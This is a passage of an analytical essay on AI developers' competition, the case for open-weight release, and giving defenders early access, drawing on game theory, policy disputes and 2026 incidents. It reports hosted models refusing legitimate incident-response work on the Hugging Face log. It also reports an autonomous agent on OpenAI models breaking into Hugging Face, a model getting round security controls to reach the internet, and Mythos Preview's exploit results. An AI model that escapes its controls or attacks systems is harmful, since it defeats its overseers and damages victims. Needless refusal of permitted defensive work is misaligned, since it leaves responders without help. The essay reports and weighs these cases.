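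The competitor clause may not survive OpenAI's rewrite of its Preparedness Framework. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to severe risks, but in August it announced that it was rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The 2025 wording is evidence of how OpenAI thought a competitor clause should work, but weaker evidence of what it would do now. Google DeepMind's chief executive has voiced a similar worry about competition. Semafor reports that he and the head of Anthropic both suggested that no single company could slow development without help from regulators.

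### When a conditional promise holds

Whether developers would keep promises like these depends on what they gain by breaking them. Suppose two developers, A and B, each have a model with a dangerous capability, and each must decide whether to release or withhold it without knowing the other's choice. The numbers below are the value of each outcome, first to A and then to B.

| | B holds back | B releases |
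|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A releases** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by doing the same and 4 by releasing. If B releases, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by releasing. A therefore does better by releasing in either case, and so does B. Both release and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

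Suppose A and B had each promised to hold back as long as the other did. A would still gain a point by breaking the promise, and would do best by breaking it while B kept its own. B can work this out too. Without some outside penalty, neither has a reason to believe the other's promise.

The result changes if a lone releaser gets 2.5 instead of 4, perhaps because customers avoid a reckless supplier or courts make it pay for the damage.

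| | B holds back | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 2.5 |
| **A releases** | 2.5, 1 | 2, 2 |

A now does better by holding back if B holds back, but still does better by releasing if B releases. Each developer wants to do what it expects the other to do, a situation known as a stag hunt. A conditional promise is self-enforcing here, because a developer that expects its rival to keep the promise gains nothing by breaking it.

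A still needs to expect B to hold back. Let *p* be the probability that B does. A gets 1 + 2*p* on average by holding back and 2 + 0.5*p* by releasing, so holding back is better only if *p* is greater than two-thirds. A developer that thinks its rival is equally likely to cheat or hold back should therefore release, even though both would like to cooperate. This makes verification very important, but it is difficult. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic argued in June 2026 that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous".

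A penalty on every release would do more than a penalty only on a developer that releases alone. If a regulator took 1.5 points from any developer that released, two developers releasing together would get 0.5 points each. Whatever B did, A would then do better by holding back, so A would not need to trust B.

Developers also face each other again with every new model, which can make cooperation possible even in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose B threatens to release everything from then on if A cheats once. By cheating, A gains one point now and loses one point in every later round. A will keep its word if it gives each round at least half the weight of the one before. The threat won't deter A, however, if the first release wins a lead that nobody can reverse.

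Developers' behaviour gives mixed evidence about whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma. In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported growing agreement that the pace of AI development might soon require a slowdown, but that no company could risk slowing down alone. In August, however, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In September it delayed training its most powerful models after one of them got round security controls and reached the internet. On 30 November, Anthropic put off training its next model until at least January. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026) reports that Anthropic called its decision proactive and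 not a response to an incident, and that both companies acknowledged the competitive disadvantage of slowing down.

Investors did not react badly to Anthropic's six-week pause. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened. One morning's share price is weak evidence, and six weeks is a short delay. Still, a developer that can pause alone for six weeks cannot claim that competition rules out any pause. It would have to explain why the delay its safeguards require is too long.

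The payoff tables include only the payoffs to developers A and B. They can show why both would release a dangerous model, but they cannot justify the release, because they omit the harm to everyone else.

### The most reckless player

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, studies the same problem with any number of developers, each choosing on a continuous scale how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger and its owner more likely to win, but past some unknown point they cause a catastrophe that harms every developer equally. The risk of catastrophe depends only on the loosest restrictions anyone chooses.

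Under that assumption, a developer that is more careful than the loosest one lowers its chance of winning without making anybody safer, so it loosens its restrictions to match. In equilibrium, where no developer can gain by changing its own choice alone, all of them choose the same level of restriction, however much they differ in what they would risk to win. The developer that values winning most determines which levels are possible, because it has the most to gain by loosening its restrictions further than the rest. If it has no reason to leave a given level, neither do the others. There is always an equilibrium in which every developer is as reckless as possible.

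Polborn works through an example in which risk rises steadily as restrictions loosen and the most eager developer values winning at a tenth of what it would lose in a catastrophe. If there are two developers and being 10 percent stronger than one's rival gives a 57 percent chance of winning, the safest equilibrium carries a catastrophe risk of about 7 percent. If the same advantage gives a 95 percent chance of winning, the risk rises to about 42 percent. So developers who fear disaster far more than they want to win can still accept a large chance of it if a small advantage makes winning very likely.

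More competitors somewhat reduce the risk in this model. With ten developers, the risks in the same two cases are about 3 and 21 percent, because a small gain in strength is less likely to beat nine rivals than one. A single developer, though, would have no reason to take any risk, since it would win anyway.

These results support the third step of Anthropic's argument, that the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. They depend heavily on the assumption that only the loosest restrictions matter. That is reasonable for an accident that would destroy everyone, since a second accident could do no further harm, but much less reasonable for misuse. If one developer sells a model that helps people break into hospitals' computers, a second developer selling another will probably add victims, because it brings new customers, lower prices and another set of safeguards that attackers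 can try to defeat. A careful developer that refuses to match its rival then prevents some harm. For most dual-use capabilities, the case for matching a reckless rival is therefore weaker than it is in Polborn's model.

### When the rival is a state

Governments and companies make the same argument about countries. They claim that if the United States restrains its developers, China will lead and a hostile state will have the most powerful AI. Gilad Abiri, a law professor, collects many examples. In 2023 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned Congress that an American pause would hand power to adversaries. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to burden developers with "European-style regulations". OpenAI told the US government that year that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. In China,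 Xi Jinping told officials in 2018 to take the high ground in core AI technologies. The country's 2023 rules for generative AI dropped a general licensing requirement from the draft, although they kept security assessments and strict controls on content.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice", which means winning first and dealing with the problems later. It works only if a short burst of speed produces a lasting lead, regulation slows developers enough to matter, and reaching the frontier first adds more security than careless deployment removes.

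Abiri mainly objects that leads in AI do not last. Methods become cheaper, researchers publish and change jobs, and weights leak or are stolen. By early 2025 the best Chinese models were close behind the best American ones despite much smaller investment and American limits on chip exports. A country that drops its safeguards to get ahead may therefore take on lasting risks for a few months' advantage.

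The evidence that regulation does little harm to competitiveness is thinner. Abiri relies partly on research into environmental rules, which often found small effects, but those findings are a poor guide to the effects of a rule that could delay a release for months. Anthropic's experience is more relevant. In its February announcement, Anthropic reported that it had introduced its ASL-3 safeguards on its own and at reasonable cost, though it doubted it could do the same with stronger safeguards.

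If leads are short, however, a pause could also erase one quickly. A lead of even a few months may be valuable if a country uses it to do something lasting, such as securing its power grid. Abiri accepts that the sacrifice could be rational if even a year's lead brought decisive benefits, but doubts that it would. The disagreement is therefore more about what anyone would do with a lead than about how long it lasts.

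Amodei's emphasis has changed since 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still holds that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and that stopping development is neither feasible nor desirable, but now argues for slowing down. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei thinks the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. On this view, a lead can be used to make time for safety, which is also the idea behind Anthropic's promise to delay when it is clearly ahead. That time may be short if Abiri is right about how quickly leads shrink.

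The national argument supports developing a capability, and perhaps regulating developers lightly, but it gives little support to releasing one. A country that wants to stay ahead of a rival state does not help itself by publishing weights that the rival can download. Even if the weights stay private, making the model generally available lets foreign customers train their own models on its answers. Someone who fears China's use of a model that finds software flaws has reason to give it to American defenders and keep it from almost everyone else.

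Each side can cite the other's arguments as proof that it must hurry. Chinese officials can point to American speeches about dominance, and American senators can quote Xi.

### The race to the top

Critics of Anthropic make a similar complaint about companies. They argue that a developer which says it is forced to race also forces its rivals to race. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic, by racing towards superintelligence, induces others to do the same. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers broke with the company in 2026, some because they believed it had pushed the industry closer to AI systems that build their own successors.

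In reply, Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that responsible practices are possible and gives rivals selfish reasons to copy them. The phrase does not mean building safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. For example, Amodei asks new recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do this, Amodei writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can have a similar effect.

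There is some evidence that rivals copy each other's safety measures. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its first one, and that California, New York and the European Union later began to require such documents. This is Anthropic's own account, and its rivals may have had other reasons, such as government pressure. Polborn's model offers a little theoretical support. If developers choose in turn instead of all at once, they settle on the safest of the possible equilibria, so it helps to have someone go first. But going first cannot sustain a level of caution that the most reckless developer would gain by abandoning.

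Anyone who argues that companies copy each other's safeguards has to consider that they may also copy each other's exceptions. Once one developer makes its promises depend on what its competitors do, it is easier for the next to do the same and harder for anyone to object. Anthropic's appendix came after OpenAI's clause, but that does not prove that the clause led to the appendix.

Amodei acknowledges the central difficulty, which is that a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He believes that Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy, and notes that the company has given up revenue and parts of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz objects that the trade is a bad one if even the highest standards in the field are inadequate, and that Amodei admits the strategy still works to some extent from second place.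 This is a strong objection because it identifies a less dangerous way to get much of the same benefit. To answer it, Anthropic would need to show how much influence it would lose by staying slightly behind the frontier, and that the loss would matter more than the acceleration it avoided.

### If everyone can say it

Another objection is that "others would do it" excuses anyone. Suppose a town has ten gun dealers, and a man who has threatened his neighbours wants to buy a rifle. Each dealer can truthfully say that refusing would make no difference, because the man would buy from another dealer. If that were a good excuse, any of them could sell him the rifle without doing wrong. The usual answer to the excuse is that a person should not take part in a harm merely because someone else is willing to, and that refusing would make no difference only because the other dealers accept the same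 excuse.

This objection applies only partly to Anthropic's argument. Anthropic claims that the world would be worse if it dropped out, because it is more careful than the developers who would remain. The least careful developer could not truthfully say this. But any developer can believe it is among the careful ones, and outsiders will often lack the evidence to show otherwise. A fair test would be whether the developer uses its position to do something its rivals would not, such as publishing a safety method that others adopt, rather than whether it has good intentions.

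A developer that passes this test has shown that it should stay in business near the frontier, but not that it must release any particular capability. It can sell a model for ordinary programming and block requests to write attack code, as Anthropic does with Claude Fable, or give the full version only to people it has vetted. Anthropic promises to keep its ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals do, so it evidently does not think that competition rules out every safeguard. A developer that wants to drop a safeguard has to explain why keeping it would make the developer lose its place near the frontier, and not just some sales.

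### Competition as a plea of necessity

Rewriting its policy in February meant Anthropic would not have to plead necessity later if a model crossed a threshold before the safeguards were ready. This was more honest than leaving in place a promise it did not expect to keep, but Anthropic could change the rule only for itself. People who had joined or supported the company because of the old promise still lost something, even if the policy's terms allowed the change.

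A developer that still has such a rule and wants to break it because of its rivals must cite a peril that is grave and near. Many of the harms are grave enough, but a race with no foreseeable end is not in itself an emergency. A critical moment in the race could be one, for instance when a rival is weeks from releasing a comparable model without safeguards, and a developer could produce evidence of it. Anthropic had no such moment to point to when it changed its policy. OpenAI's clause is closer to the right form, because it applies only after a rival has released a high-risk system and OpenAI has confirmed that the risks have changed.

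The release must also avert the peril, and the argument is weakest here because releasing a second dangerous model does not withdraw the first. The release may help if defenders can use the new model against attackers who already have the old one, but the developer could give it to defenders without giving it to everyone. It may also help if the revenue pays for safety research that would otherwise not happen, but then the developer needs to show that the research will reduce the danger by more than the release adds, and soon enough to matter.

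As an alternative, *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposed that when tests reveal dangerous capabilities in one developer's model, other developers should also pause related work, and that all should resume only after putting adequate precautions in place. Anthropic said in June 2026 that a credible slowdown would need several well-funded developers in more than one country to stop on the same terms and check on one another. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reports that the company conceded that pausing alone would be easier, but argued that this would mostly hand the lead to whoever continued. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes OpenAI's view that democratic governments should set the rules and that no single company should decide the pace.

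A joint pause or a new law is difficult to arrange, but it can still be an alternative to release. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies had petitioned Washington by the end of July to support an international framework for slowing development, and Amodei has since proposed legislation. While such efforts have a real chance of succeeding, a developer cannot claim that release is necessary. That claim becomes stronger if serious attempts fail, and the record of lobbying that Anthropic must publish in its Risk Reports would be useful evidence of such attempts. A developer that had lobbied against regulation would deserve less sympathy if it argued that its rivals were unregulated.

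The harm a release causes must be proportionate to the harm it averts, counting everyone's interests. Losing market share harms the developer and its shareholders, but it matters to the public only to the extent that the developer would have used its position for the public's benefit. Most of the people at risk from a cyberattack or an engineered virus have no stake in which company leads. Anthropic requires its board and trust to approve any decision that relies heavily on the risks rivals pose. This adds a check on its managers, but neither body represents the people at risk.

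Finally, the developer must not have helped create the danger. Every leading company has contributed substantially to the race, and Amodei says that being ahead speeds up the field. Like the camper who started the forest fire, such a company might still be right to take the least harmful option left, but it would owe compensation to the people its model harmed.

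## The argument that the public benefits from open release

Advocates of open weights think release helps the public whatever rivals do, because people with their own copy of a model can do things that a hosted service does not allow. A developer that justifies release by citing its rivals, by contrast, presents it as a regrettable step.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in 2024 that the public benefits from open release, when the company was publishing its Llama models. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that "open-source is necessary for a positive AI future". Meta's reasons were partly commercial. As Commey summarises them, businesses wanted to adapt models to their own needs, keep sensitive data on their own machines, avoid being tied to one supplier, and pay less. Meta also acknowledged that it would benefit from wide use of Llama.

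Zuckerberg was more guarded in 2025, writing that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that in an August 2026 essay he again defended open source as the fairer path and warned against concentrated control of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, who wants governments to arrange a pause, asked why Meta thought that it or anyone else could control superintelligence. His objection is a reason not to build superintelligence at all, and it applies equally to a company that doesn't release its model.

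The US government has adopted much of the case for openness. Commey reports that the government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supports open-weight models and wider access to computing power, but also calls for stricter enforcement of chip export limits. A national-security memorandum of June 2026 directs agencies to ensure that no vendor can unilaterally disable their mission systems. Advocates of open weights want everyone to have the same independence from vendors.

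### The benefits claimed

The fullest recent statement of this argument is Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July. In *Open letters about AI development* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison counted 235 companies among its signatories. They include Nvidia, Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which was added later, but not Anthropic.

The signatories first argue that a university or start-up can build on a published model instead of training its own, and save the most expensive models for what they call "genuine frontier problems". The resulting competition should lower prices even for customers who never download a model.

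Open weights also give an organisation control over its data and its tools. A hospital can keep patient records in-house and go on using the version it has tested for as long as it likes. Anthropic's customers did not have that control when the company suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, whereas a downloaded model would have kept running.

Outside scrutiny is the benefit most closely tied to safety. The signatories warn that closed models can fail "in ways that outsiders cannot detect". Researchers who have the weights can examine a model's internal workings, retrain it to see what others might make it do, and repeat an experiment later on exactly the same model. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, said in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

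The signatories also argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so "defenders need access to models with comparable capabilities". Many independent defenders may find more vulnerabilities than one well-equipped laboratory, since they know different programs, languages and local systems. But as Commey points out, additional users improve protection only when fixes are deployed. A power station remains vulnerable until it installs a patch, however many people can write one.

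The signatories say that relying on a few closed models creates "a small number of single points of failure" and leaves critical technology with a few providers.

Many of those who make these arguments would profit from open weights. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers to run them on. Developers of closed models have the opposite interest, because they earn money from customers who cannot leave. Commey notes that a company may publish too much when a free model undercuts a competitor and misuse harms other people, or withhold too much when it profits from customers' dependence. Because both sides have a financial interest, there is reason to look for evidence that doesn't depend on trusting either.

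### The Hugging Face investigation

Eight days before the letter, Hugging Face had given the letter's supporters an example. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, dates the attack on the company to 9–13 July. An autonomous agent got in through a malicious dataset, collected credentials and moved through several internal computer clusters. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion, and staff then had to work out what the agent had done from a log of more than 17,000 events.

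They first tried commercial hosted models. Analysing the log meant submitting real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Forlini reports that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work.

The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own computers. They used it to reconstruct the timeline, trace which credentials the agent had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face said this took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials it contained, inside the company.

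In *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026), Willison called the episode "the strongest case yet" that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded that safety requires "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". In its disclosure, the company was more measured. It advised defenders to have a capable self-hosted model ready before an incident, but added that the experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Boudier (2026) soon expanded the advice on self-hosting into a guide, *Be Ready Before the Attack*.

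The attack itself supports neither side of the debate about open weights. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that the agent was running on its models, so the attack did not depend on published weights. Commey points out that there is also no evidence that publishing those models' weights would have prevented the intrusion.

It is also unclear how much GLM-5.2 contributed. Nobody analysed the same log with conventional tools, or with a hosted model whose safeguards the provider had relaxed, and nobody knows how often hosted models refuse such requests. Hugging Face is an unusual victim because its business is hosting AI models and its staff know how to run them. A small clinic might have had access to a suitable model but nobody able to set it up.

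Providers could have remedied the refusals without publishing weights. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme for cybersecurity after the attack, and earlier membership might have made the switch unnecessary. Diana Kelley, the security chief at Noma Security, said in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* that no leading provider offered incident responders a verified way to bypass its safeguards. Commey proposes an emergency mode that would authorise an identified responder for one case, in an isolated workspace with tamper-evident logs.

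Such a mode would still require the victim to send stolen credentials to an outside company. To avoid that, responders need to run a model on their own machines, but Commey notes that the developer doesn't have to publish it for them to do so. A developer could license the weights privately to hospitals and power companies. The Hugging Face case is therefore good evidence that some defenders need a local copy, but weaker evidence that everyone should have one.

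### Checking a claim of public benefit

The same reasoning applies to other benefits. Someone checking a claim that open release benefits the public should ask who gains, how much, what they would have had without the release, and whether gated access would have given them the same thing.

Suppose a developer publishes a model that summarises medical records and claims it will save 500 hospitals 1,000 staff hours each per year, or 500,000 hours in total. Of those hospitals, 350 could have bought an equally good hosted service under a privacy contract, and another 50 have neither the computers nor the staff to run the model. The release therefore saves additional hours only at the other 100 hospitals. They save 100,000 hours a year, a fifth of the claimed total. If the free model also forced the hosted service to halve its price, the 350 hospitals would save money but no additional hours.

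A public-interest argument for open release has to leave out benefits that people would have received anyway. If an alternative to release was possible but nobody would have provided it, it can still defeat a plea of necessity, but it does not reduce the benefit of the release.

The claimed benefits differ in how easily a developer could deliver them by other means.

| Claimed benefit | Who gains directly | What a developer could offer without publishing weights |
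|---|---|---|
| Scrutiny and research | Outside researchers | Much of it, if they may inspect and retrain the model and publish what they find |
| Privacy and local control | Organisations with confidential data and their own computers | Private copies under licence |
| Lower cost | Heavy users, and customers of competing services | Lower prices, though it may have little reason to cut them |
| Many independent defenders | People who use the software they protect | Gated access, which will tend to miss volunteers and small organisations |
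| Independence from a few firms | Anyone a firm could overcharge or cut off | Very little, since the firm could revoke whatever it offered |

Cost savings are the easiest of these benefits to measure, but they vary between organisations. Meta claimed that developers could run its largest Llama 3.1 model on their own infrastructure for about half the price of using OpenAI's GPT-4o. An organisation will save less if its machines sit idle at night or if it has to hire engineers to maintain them.

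In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated the cost of an attempt to attack a simulated computer network using 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models process). The attempt would cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese open-weight models. Commey warns that these figures use advertised prices and leave out labour and hardware. DeepSeek V4-Pro is roughly seventy times cheaper than Opus for companies testing their own defences, but attackers get the same saving.

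### Safety research against pandemic deaths

*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* is the most explicit attempt to weigh a scientific benefit of open weights against lives. The benefit is faster research into keeping AI systems under human control. The essay, written soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, concerns models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons.

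The essay estimates that publishing such models would cause about 100,000 more expected deaths a year than if only well-guarded hosted models had this ability. Most of those deaths come from a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which the essay says killed around 30 million people. It puts the increase at somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points a year. An increase of 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths, so reaching 100,000 requires an increase of about a third of a point or some deadlier pandemics. The estimate depends heavily on how many moderately competent bioterrorists exist, and the author stresses the uncertainty. One commenter objected that terrorists already have ways of causing mass casualties and rarely seem to choose the most destructive.

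If a life is valued at $1 million to $10 million, 100,000 deaths a year cost $100 billion to $1 trillion. To offset that, publishing the weights would have to raise GDP by about 0.1 to 1 percent more than offering the same model as a hosted service. The author doubts that it would, so economic benefits alone would not be enough for the release to pass the public-interest test.

The author nevertheless thinks that the benefits probably outweigh the deaths, because open weights would reduce the much larger danger of an AI takeover. The author puts the chance of a takeover at roughly 30 percent and expected deaths from takeover and other AI causes at perhaps 20 percent of humanity. Open weights would lower this risk by letting outside researchers retrain models, study their internal workings and use versions that do not refuse requests. They would also make the public more aware of what AI can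 do.

With 8 billion people alive, 20 percent is 1.6 billion deaths. The benefit of a year of open release would match its harm if it reduced that figure by 100,000, or from 20 percent to 19.99875 percent. Nobody could measure an effect that small, or even be sure of its direction, since open weights, as the author concedes, also help outsiders make AI more powerful. Someone who expected 1.6 million deaths from advanced AI instead of 1.6 billion would need the research to remove a sixteenth of the danger. The conclusion therefore depends much more on how dangerous advanced AI is than on what researchers do with open weights.

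One commenter looked for safety research that used the full weights of DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models, found little, and reported that researchers mostly used smaller models with 8 or 32 billion parameters. If that is right, developers could publish small models and withhold the largest, and researchers would keep most of the benefit until the small ones became dangerous too. Other commenters pointed to work on a model with 70 billion parameters and expected researchers to move to larger ones.

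Gated access could also provide much of the benefit of open release. The essay accepts that open weights would be substantially less valuable if companies gave safety researchers better access to their models. Its author declines to campaign for release, calling it "a large tax in blood" in exchange for an uncertain reduction in a later risk.

### Copies that nobody can recall

The July letter concedes that developers lose control of published weights. How much harm this does depends on what developers learn later.

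Suppose a model brings benefits worth 10 a year for ten years, but there is a 1 in 10 chance that, at the end of the first year, someone discovers a misuse that does 50 in harm in each of the nine years left. If the weights are public, the expected value is 100 − 0.1 × 450 = 55. If the developer hosts the model and withdraws it as soon as the misuse appears, the expected value is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 10 = 91. The ability to withdraw the model is worth 36, more than three years of its benefits.

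This assumes that hosting delivers all the benefits of the open model. If privacy rules or prices shut out so many users that hosting delivers only half of them, its value falls to 45.5 and publishing is better. The two options are equal when hosting delivers about 60 percent. Irreversibility therefore counts against publishing but does not necessarily outweigh the benefits. Developers can reduce this disadvantage by looking for misuses before they publish, as OpenAI did when it tested its gpt-oss models with adversarial retraining.

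Closed systems can also cause irreversible losses. Thieves may copy a provider's weights, a government may take control of the provider, or one fault may disable thousands of customers at once. Supporters of open release also value its permanence, although it worries critics. According to Axios, supporters see it as a strength that no single company can control who uses an open model or how.

Users can also remove an open model's safeguards, and many do. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found that in July Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", which mean that someone has removed the refusals. George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, called such models "certainly problematic", although CrowdStrike had signed the July letter. The count does not measure harm, since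 many of the models may be too weak to help a criminal, and some users want them for fiction or legitimate security work. Default safeguards still stop people who would not bother to remove them or look for a copy without them.

The case for openness is harder to make in biology than in software. In July 2026 Anthropic published Amodei's reply to the letter, in which he worried that a capable model might let someone quickly weaponise a pandemic virus with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. A software maintainer can use the same model as the attacker and ship a repair the same week, but a vaccine team that gets an instant answer from a model must still run trials, build factories and reach patients. The claim that many defenders outweigh a few attackers therefore needs separate evidence in each field.

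Developers can make open models less dangerous without closing them. The essay on biological weapons recommends removing virology data from the training material, which might cut the risk by half or two-thirds, though a determined user could retrain the model on the missing data. It also recommends that DNA synthesis companies screen their orders and customers. Screening would also help against users of closed models, and the author thinks it could eliminate most of the risk until models can substantially help with advanced weapons research.

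### The dispute over Chinese models

These arguments became urgent in July 2026, when reports suggested that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones, but Axios pointed out that the government had not yet settled detailed safety standards for American models. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the government viewed Chinese distillation (training one model on another's outputs) as a form of theft.

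Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, and other critics said that the resulting scrutiny could lead to regulatory capture, with safety rules protecting the largest companies from competition. But neither company called for a ban. OpenAI signed the letter, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that "having more models is a good thing" (Fortune, 2026).

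In reply, Amodei denied that Anthropic had ever sought a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Amodei argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would do nothing about misuse, because those businesses are unlikely to be the attackers. Amodei instead proposed tighter chip controls, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The tests would have to be global to work, so they would need China's agreement.

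In *Openness Made All of This Possible*, the Open Source Initiative argued that proposed restrictions would push start-ups towards a few proprietary services, at prices set by the companies that wanted the restrictions. It also argued that local control solves the security problem for many organisations. It added that research it had cited to the government found no evidence that open-weight models were more vulnerable to misuse than closed ones. This last point is weaker than it sounds, because developers can monitor hosted models for misuse but not downloaded ones, so some misuse of open models will go unrecorded.

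Amodei and the signatories agree on more than the dispute suggested. Both reject a ban and want narrow legal remedies for unlawful distillation. They differ over what should happen when nobody knows how dangerous a model is. The letter favours protections against "real and demonstrated harms", whereas Amodei wants developers to test for dangers before release. Waiting for demonstrated harm is reasonable when a developer can withdraw the product afterwards, but open models cannot be withdrawn once released, so it is a poor rule for the most capable ones. Large companies can afford expensive tests more easily than small ones, although Amodei supports exempting less capable models altogether.

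*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by October the government had neither banned the models nor put their developers on its trade blacklist. In November the Commerce Department announced a rule on access to advanced chips through foreign data centres, but it did not cover the use of published weights (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026).

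### When publishing could be necessary

The benefits of lower prices, better research and stronger competition build up over years. A developer that publishes for these reasons usually breaks no rule and faces no emergency, so it is making a public-interest argument. Zuckerberg's 2024 statement is also a public-interest argument, although it uses the word "necessary". It describes what a good future requires in the long run and does not identify a disaster that publishing a particular model would prevent.

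The argument for open release becomes a necessity argument when the developer's own safety framework requires it to withhold the model. The Hugging Face attack would not have justified breaking such a rule, even if GLM-5.2 had still been unpublished, because Z.ai could have sent the weights to one known victim instead of publishing them.

The argument that open release guards against concentrated power has a similar difficulty. The harm could be enormous, but usually no one can say when it would happen, and publishing a model does not give ordinary people the computers to run it. A developer with evidence that one company or government was about to gain lasting control would have a better case, provided that publishing would weaken that control and that courts, legislatures or rival developers could not do so in time.

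A wider attack would come closest to justifying open release. Suppose criminals are breaking into thousands of small water companies. The companies cannot send their records to a hosted service, and the developer has no time to identify and vet them. Private copies would reach too few of them, so publication might be the only way to help the rest. The developer would still have to show that the water companies could run the model, since otherwise only the criminals would benefit from it.

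## The argument for giving defenders access first

Publishing a model to help water companies would also give it to criminals who did not have it yet. A developer can try to avoid this by giving defenders access first. Anthropic did this on 7 April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, and gave it only to organisations it had picked.

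The argument for giving defenders access first is that the same skill finds flaws for repair and for attack, so it matters who uses it first. Suppose a browser contains 100 flaws that a new model can find. If the developer releases the model to everyone on the same day, thieves and maintainers can find the flaws at the same time, and the thieves can exploit each one until users install a repair. If the maintainers get the model three months earlier and repair 60 flaws, the thieves start with 40. Early access would help much less against an engineered virus, because defences against one take years to prepare.

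This reasoning supports delaying general release, not restricting it permanently. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares the model with fuzzers, programs that feed software random input until it crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now a standard tool of defence. The Anthropic researchers expect powerful models to favour defenders too, once programmers routinely use them to remove flaws before shipping new code. They worry that attackers could gain more than defenders during the transition if AI companies release models carelessly.

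### What Mythos Preview could do

Carlini and colleagues attribute Mythos Preview's skill at attacking software to general improvements in programming, reasoning and unsupervised work, which also made it better at repairing software. Anthropic did not train it specifically for attacks. To look for unknown flaws, the researchers placed a program in a container with no internet connection, asked the model in a short paragraph to find a vulnerability, and let it read the code and experiment. Another copy of the model then judged whether the reported flaw was real and important.

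They also measured how well Mythos Preview could turn known flaws into exploits (code that takes advantage of them). The flaws were in Firefox 147's JavaScript engine, and Mozilla had already fixed them in the next version. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times, while Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best earlier model, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. The test left out the browser's sandbox and other outer defences, so these exploits would not have been enough to take over an ordinary user's computer.

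In a broader comparison, the researchers ran their models on about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects and used a five-step scale to grade the worst crash each model could cause. Opus 4.6 got past the second step once. Mythos Preview reached the top step, full control over what the program does next, on ten fully patched targets.

Some of the flaws the model found were old, including a 27-year-old one that let attackers remotely crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The search that found it took a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked the model to find a way to take over a machine remotely, left it running overnight and had a working exploit in the morning. That result is more worrying than the age of the flaws because it means an attacker would need much less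 skill.

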